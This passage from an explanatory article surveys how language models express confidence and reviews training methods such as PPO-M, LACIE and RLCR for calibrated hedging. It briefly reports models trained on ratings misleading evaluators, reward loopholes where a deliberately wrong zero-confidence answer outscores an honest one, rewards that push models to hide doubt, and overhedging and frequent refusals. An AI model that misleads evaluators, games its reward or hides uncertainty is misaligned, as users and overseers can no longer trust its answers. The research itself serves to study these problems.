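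The rise from 46.7% to 70.2% is therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. It may still be informative about questions that a model cannot answer, where the model can earn the reward only by sounding right. Wen and colleagues also found that models trained on correctness itself misled evaluators far less often when their answers were wrong.

### Recent models

The effect of ratings is harder to study in the leading models of 2026. Outside researchers usually can't repeat the GPT-3 comparison, because companies rarely release the earlier versions of their flagship models. Developers also train these models on much besides human ratings, including right-or-wrong grades and feedback from AI judges.

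Such training can also reduce expressions of doubt in a model's written reasoning. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a model trained with GRPO used far fewer self-correcting phrases, such as "wait" and "let me reconsider", than the base model on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. These phrases come before the final answer, so a user may never see them.

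The clearest change is that some recent models decline to answer much more often. In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half of the questions, while the older o4-mini declined almost none. The newer model still answered nearly as many correctly.

Kalai and colleagues' tests with stated penalties suggest that some models can also withhold answers when told to. GPT-5 got half of the questions right when errors carried no penalty. If it had answered every question the same way with a penalty of one point per error, it would have scored zero. It scored 0.18, so it must have withheld more wrong answers than right ones, though it still guessed too often.

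These tests count refusals, but a model that never refuses can still give useful warnings if its stated confidence is accurate. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found large errors in the stated confidence of two small OpenAI models from 2025. The calibration error was 0.33 for GPT-5-mini and 0.27 for GPT-5-nano when they labelled how funny edited headlines were, and 0.62 and 0.45 when they labelled an aspect of emotion in texts. These labels depend on human judgment, so the models might be better calibrated on facts such as capital cities.

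A model that estimates its uncertainty correctly must still put it into the right words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested this step separately by giving nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, sets of simulated predictions about events such as floods. The models had to describe how likely the event was, on a seven-step scale from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and how uncertain the prediction was, on a second scale. They mostly chose the same phrase when they were given the same numbers again, but their phrases didn't reliably get stronger as the numbers rose, particularly on the second scale. Giving them the key statistics directly didn't solve the problem.

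Six of the nine models have eight billion parameters or fewer, so these overall results may not describe GPT-5.4. The scoring may also make the models look worse than they are, because models lose points for leaving a phrase unused. All the simulated predictions were fairly precise, with a standard deviation of about seven percentage points at most, so a model might reasonably never call one "completely uncertain".

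Models can also hedge too much. In the tests by Rathi and colleagues, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, hedged in most of its Japanese answers but very few of its English ones. Its accuracy is unlikely to have differed that much between the languages, so it was probably hedging too much in Japanese, too little in English, or both. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude warns against needless caveats, which suggests that the company still sees overhedging as a risk but doesn't show how common it is.

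## Training experiments that reward calibrated hedging

Ordinary training on ratings unintentionally changes how often models hedge. Several research groups have designed rewards to make a model sound sure when it is right and doubtful when it is wrong. Most train the model to state a number, such as "Confidence: 8", because a number is much easier for a program to score than "I think". A few work with whole responses or verbal hedges instead.

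### Correcting the reward model

As described earlier, Leng and colleagues found that reward models favour answers with high confidence ratings, even when the answers are bad. Their first remedy, PPO-M, retrains the reward model before PPO begins:

1. Take preference pairs in which the chosen answer clearly scores higher than the rejected one.
2. Add an instruction to rate confidence from 0 to 10, and make two copies of each answer, one with a random high rating and one with a random low rating.
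3. Train the reward model to prefer the high rating on the chosen answer and the low rating on the rejected one.

If raters chose "It's Nouakchott" over "It's Nouadhibou", the reward model learns to score Nouakchott higher with a confidence of 9 than with a 2, and Nouadhibou higher with a 2 than with a 9. Low confidence then lowers the score of the better answer and raises the score of the worse one, so both h and g are positive.

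Their second remedy, PPO-C, keeps the reward model and corrects its scores during training. It removes the confidence rating from an answer, scores the rest, and compares that score, r, with a running average of recent scores. If r is at or above the average, PPO-C adds 0.5 × |r| × (s − 0.5), where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If r is below the average, it subtracts the same amount.

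Suppose the running average is 3. A score of 4 becomes 4.8 if the model stated a confidence of 0.9, and 3.4 if it stated 0.2. A score of 2 becomes 1.6 if the model stated 0.9, and 2.3 if it stated 0.2.

Neither method teaches a model to say exactly how sure it is. In PPO-C, the adjustment is proportional to the stated confidence, so a model that maximised its reward would always state 0 or 10. The unsquared penalty discussed earlier has the same problem. PPO-M only teaches the reward model that high stated confidence suits good answers and low stated confidence suits bad ones, so the reward model learns little about when a 5 would be right.

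Leng and colleagues tested both methods on a Llama 3 model and a Mistral model. On the professional exams described in the previous section, adding requests for confidence scores to the training prompts had left Llama 3 with a calibration error of 0.55. PPO-M's retrained reward model brought this down to 0.43, the same as after ordinary PPO without those requests. PPO-M usually did better on other tests, and Llama 3's calibration error was lower than after ordinary PPO in 11 of 12 comparisons. In school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.19. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, about half of that fall came from the rise in accuracy from 74% to 77%.

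They also measured discrimination, the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. They describe both methods as consistently better on this measure, but in their results for Llama 3, PPO-M did worse than ordinary PPO in 7 of the 12 comparisons and never scored above 0.67. PPO-M seems to have mostly lowered the model's confidence in general, which is a reasonable correction for an overconfident model but doesn't help a reader work out which answers to check.

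Neither method noticeably reduced the models' general quality. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that an AI judge scores out of 10, Llama 3 scored 8.00 after ordinary PPO and 8.05 with either method. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical requests, it scored 14.6 after ordinary PPO and 14.1 with either method. Mistral's Arena-Hard score fell slightly with PPO-M and rose slightly with PPO-C. Leng and colleagues also adapted PPO-M for models trained directly on preference data and report that this version cut calibration error by more than half on three of six question sets.

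### Training a speaker against a listener

Confidence ratings leave out much of what makes an answer sound sure. One model in Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, supported its answers with invented memories of seeing a film in the theatre. A reader could find that convincing even though it contains no strengthener. LACIE, the training method in that paper, therefore looks at the effect of the whole response on a listener. It works as follows:

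1. A speaker model answers each trivia question ten times, in full sentences, with an instruction to express its confidence.
2. The researchers extract the short answer from each response and check it against an answer key.
3. A second model, the listener, reads the response with the short answer blanked out and gives a probability that it would accept it. A probability above 0.66, the median in the training data, counts as acceptance.
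4. The researchers rank responses to the same question by whether the listener's decision matched the answer key.
5. They train the speaker directly on about 14,000 of the resulting pairs, without a reward model.

The listener stands in for someone who doesn't know the answer and has to go by the wording. The researchers told it to ignore its own knowledge, but it had trouble doing so. If it recognised Nouakchott as the capital of Mauritania, it might accept "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott", and the speaker would get no useful feedback on how doubtful it sounded. The risk was greatest when one model played both roles, because earlier work had found that AI judges prefer their own outputs. The researchers therefore blanked out the answer, which left the listener much like the trivia players who saw only the openings of Marvin's responses.

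The ranking has three levels, from best to worst:

- a right answer that the listener accepts, or a wrong answer that it rejects
- a right answer that it rejects
- a wrong answer that it accepts

If the listener accepts plain answers and rejects hedged ones, LACIE ranks plain Nouakchott (the right answer) and hedged Nouadhibou (a wrong one) joint first, hedged Nouakchott next and plain Nouadhibou last. LACIE can rank a hedged wrong answer above a hedged right one because it is mainly meant to teach the speaker how to word its answers. The ranking that Fein and colleagues propose puts every right answer at least level with every wrong one.

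The researchers ranked accepted errors last out of caution, because someone who rejects a right answer can still look it up, while someone who accepts a wrong one has been misled. In the trivia game, confident errors had also done lasting damage to trust. Training gives accepted errors extra weight by adding pairs in which a rejected right answer is preferred to an accepted wrong one. If each level in the ranking were worth one point, a hedge would lose 1 point on a right answer and gain 2 on a wrong one, so hedging would raise the expected score whenever the chance of being right was below 67%. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that developers who care more about usability might choose a different ranking.

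### How people responded to LACIE's answers

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then tested the method with five crowd workers, who played a trivia game in which they accepted or rejected a teammate's answers. The answers came from a Mistral model, which answered the same 100 questions before and after LACIE training. The researchers left out questions whose answers the workers already knew, leaving 79 answers from before training and 78 from after. The last row of the table is what remains after subtracting the other three rows.

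| Answer and decision | Before LACIE | After LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right, rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong, accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong, rejected | 10 | 24 |

Workers accepted 47% fewer wrong answers after the training, a statistically significant drop, and rejected only one more right answer. Their decisions were right 52% of the time before training and 69% after. Rejecting every answer would have been right about 53% of the time in both cases, so greater suspicion alone doesn't explain the improvement. In the puzzle experiment, by contrast, hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty lowered trust without helping people tell right moves from wrong ones.

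But each version gave only 37 right answers in this test, so a moderate increase in wrongly rejected answers could easily have gone unnoticed. Wrong rejections rose more in the automated test with 1,000 questions, where the simulated listener's recall, the share of right answers it accepted, fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

Part of that fall came from the trained model saying it didn't know. It gave no answer to 25% of the questions in the automated test, compared with about 1% before training, although the training data contained no such responses. Its refusals were mostly sensible, since the original model was much less accurate on those questions. Some of the result with people may therefore come from refusals, which give them no answer to accept, rather than from hedges.

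Training on correctness alone had a smaller effect. The researchers trained another copy of the model to prefer right answers to wrong ones, with no listener. The simulated listener's discrimination was 0.54 for the original model, 0.58 for this copy and 0.74 for the one trained with LACIE. Evidently, the training had to include feedback on how the model sounded as well as on whether it was right.

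The improvement carried over to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The benchmark's AI judges rated 55% of answers truthful, up from 27%, and 90% informative, down from 99%. The trained model could also be rude. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it said December with 100% confidence and gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its reason. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that people might not want a teammate like this.

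### Rewarding an accurate confidence number

A program with an answer key can also score stated confidence without a listener. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduced RLCR, the method mentioned earlier that gives a point for a right answer and subtracts a Brier penalty. The model reasons about a question, answers it, analyzes what might be wrong with its answer, and states its confidence from 0 to 1.

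Not every proper scoring rule would work in place of the Brier score. The best-known alternative, the logarithmic score, has a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the confidence the model gave to the actual outcome, so the penalty has no upper limit. A model that states 1% confidence in a correct answer loses about 4.6 points, far more than the one point it earns for being right.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right about Mauritania's capital and says so. Under the logarithmic score, it loses 0.69 points whether it is right or wrong, so its average reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It would earn more, exactly zero, by using the loophole described earlier and naming Paris with zero confidence. A deliberately wrong answer earns more on average than an honest one whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. Under the Brier score, the honest 50% answer earns an average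 of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and an honest answer never earns less on average than naming Paris, whatever the chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues prove the general condition, which is that at any stated confidence, the penalty for a right answer must not exceed the penalty for a wrong one by more than the reward for being right. Under the Brier score, this difference is at most one point, which equals the reward for a right answer. Under the logarithmic score, the difference grows without limit as confidence approaches zero, so a larger reward for right answers would reduce the problem but not remove it. They also point out that two earlier methods rewarded only calibration, which left the loophole open.

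The researchers trained a Qwen model with seven billion parameters on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason for doubt. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on new tasks | Calibration error on new tasks |
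|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with RLCR was far better calibrated than the one trained on correctness alone, with almost the same accuracy. Some of that advantage comes from practice, because the correctness-only model never had to state its confidence during training. The third row shows a tougher comparison, in which the researchers trained a second model only to predict whether the first one's answers were right. RLCR still did slightly better with a single model.

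Unlike PPO-M, RLCR also improved discrimination. The chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one was 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the new tasks, compared with 0.50 on both after training on correctness alone. The stated confidence could therefore give readers some help in deciding what to check.

The results on new tasks are weaker than those on HotpotQA. An average error of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true. In a second experiment, the researchers trained on mathematics problems and again tested the model on other subjects. On those subjects, RLCR's error was 0.25, about half that of the correctness-only model, but its accuracy was 1.6 points lower. Showing the model examples of well-written analyses before training reduced the error to 0.18 but lowered accuracy by another seven points.

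Asking a model to analyze its uncertainty helped much less than changing the reward. Requiring the correctness-only model to write an analysis before stating its confidence lowered its error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. Making the RLCR model skip the analysis raised its error only to 0.09. A newer method, *RL-ARC* (2026), builds on the same combination of correctness and a Brier penalty.

### Penalising lucky answers

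RLCR gives a right answer a smaller but still positive reward when the model states low confidence. *Beyond Correctness* (He, Ren and colleagues, 2025) treats such answers as failures. Its goal is to improve reasoning in small models, which can reach a right answer by luck. A model that guesses at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, and rewarding correctness then reinforces whatever bad reasoning led to the guess.

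The researchers measured confidence by consistency rather than wording. They counted an answer as certain if it appeared in at least half of the repeated attempts at the question. They then trained a reward model on about 20,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, the preferred answer was both correct and certain, and the other was wrong, uncertain or both.

A Qwen model trained with this reward model averaged 53.1% on four tests of science, mathematics, logic and general knowledge. It averaged 49.9% when the reward came only from checking the final answer, and 46.8% with no further training. Penalising lucky answers seems to have helped the model reason, though the experiment didn't measure whether it became better calibrated.

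Training against this reward model could well make a model hide its doubt. The reward model reads only one response, so it has to detect inconsistency from the text. He and colleagues suggest that a version trained on confidence alone had learned to recognise wording associated with uncertainty. If that wording includes hedges, a hedge on a right answer loses points. The training pairs never compare a certain wrong answer with an uncertain wrong one, so they give the reward model no reason to score a wrong answer higher for hedging. In the most common type of pair, the rejected answer was both wrong and uncertain, which could teach the reward model to penalise doubt in general. If hedging loses points on right answers and doesn't help, or also loses points, on wrong ones, a model would do best by never hedging.

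That may not matter for a developer who only wants more right answers. RLCR is for a developer who wants users to know which answers to check, so it penalizes low confidence in right answers as well as high confidence in wrong ones. If a model states 30% confidence instead of 100%, its reward is 0.49 points lower when the answer is right and 0.91 points higher when the answer is wrong.

### Fitting the words to the confidence

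Chatbot users mostly read sentences, so developers also need to turn confidence estimates into words. In 2020, Mielke and colleagues used a separate probe to estimate a chatbot's confidence, then gave the chatbot a code that controlled how confident it sounded. Later work uses a much wider range of phrases to express confidence.

Tao and colleagues used crowd workers' scores for hedged phrases to train a small model that estimates how confident a sentence sounds. On a scale from 0 to 100, its root-mean-square error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 with a simple prompt. It also scored the answers to a large question set in about a second, while GPT-5 took 11 minutes. This speed matters because training may require scoring a huge number of answers. But most of the test phrases expressed moderate confidence, so the small model's accuracy on very strong or very weak phrases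 is less certain.

Tao and colleagues then used it to measure hedging in current models. Prompting the models to hedge when unsure reduced calibration error but left it large. On SimpleQA, for example, the error fell from 0.48 to 0.34 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.30 to 0.19 for a large Qwen model. They also fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on their collection of hedged phrases, and report better calibration and discrimination on several question sets.

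Yeh and colleagues leave the model as it is and edit its answers afterwards. In the version that worked best, their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question 20 times, group the answers by meaning, and use the share in the largest group as its confidence.
2. Correct this figure with a formula fitted to earlier answers that the researchers had marked right or wrong.
3. Find five hedging phrases that express about the same level of confidence.
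4. Have a language model rewrite the answer with the help of those phrases.

Suppose a model answers "Nouakchott" in 12 of 20 attempts, for a confidence of 60%. If earlier answers with that much agreement were right only 45% of the time, the method selects phrases that convey about 45%. Without this correction, the wording would match the model's confidence but not necessarily its accuracy.

Across five open models, this method reduced calibration error by an average of 45% to 59%, depending on the question set. It also worked better than telling the models to hedge. When the researchers gave the rewriting model only the corrected confidence estimate, without the phrase list, its wording matched the estimate less closely. Looking up suitable phrases seems to work better than letting a language model choose them.

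The main weakness is that no people judged the rewritten answers. Three small language models estimated how confident each answer would sound to a reader. The researchers checked these models against the human scores that Tao and colleagues had collected, but the models had also scored the phrases in the list, so the method may have partly learned to fit their scoring. Human readers might score the answers differently, since people often disagree about how confident the same hedge sounds.

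### Training without an answer key

Many questions people ask chatbots have no answer key. The methods differ in how much they depend on one, and few have been tested on people.

| Method | Does it need an answer key? | Who or what judged the results? |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-M and PPO-C | No, they use preference data or a reward model | Answer keys for calibration, AI judges for quality |
| LACIE | Yes, in training | A simulated listener, then five people |
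| RLCR | Yes, in training | Answer keys |
| He and colleagues' reward model | Yes, in training | Answer keys |
| Tao and colleagues' confidence estimator | No, it learns from people's scores for phrases | People's scores for other phrases |
| Yeh and colleagues' rewriting | Yes, to fit the correction | AI models for the wording, marked answers for calibration |

PPO-M and PPO-C are the easiest to use on open-ended requests, but they treat the higher-rated answer as the correct one. If raters preferred a persuasive answer that was wrong, PPO-M would train the reward model to favour high confidence in it. Keeping only pairs with a clear difference in score doesn't help if the reward model makes the same mistake as the raters. On questions about advice or style, a high rating may just mean that people will like the answer. Leng and colleagues' instruction allows for this, because it tells the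 model to state how sure it is that its answer is "accurate or helpful".

A developer could instead train calibrated hedging on questions with known answers and hope that it carries over to questions without them. The results so far are mixed. RLCR's calibration error was 0.03 on the task it was trained on but 0.21 on new tasks. The rewriting method's results were more encouraging, as a correction fitted on one question set reduced calibration error on the others by 30% to 62%. But all of these tests used questions with known answers, because the researchers couldn't otherwise have measured calibration.

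A long answer such as a biography may contain dozens of claims, and a single confidence rating at the end doesn't tell the reader which ones to doubt. LACIE trains on full sentences but checks only one short answer in each response, and the rewriting method also starts from one confidence estimate per answer. A developer could split a biography into separate claims and estimate the confidence in each, but would still need a way to check the claims to know whether the estimates were accurate.
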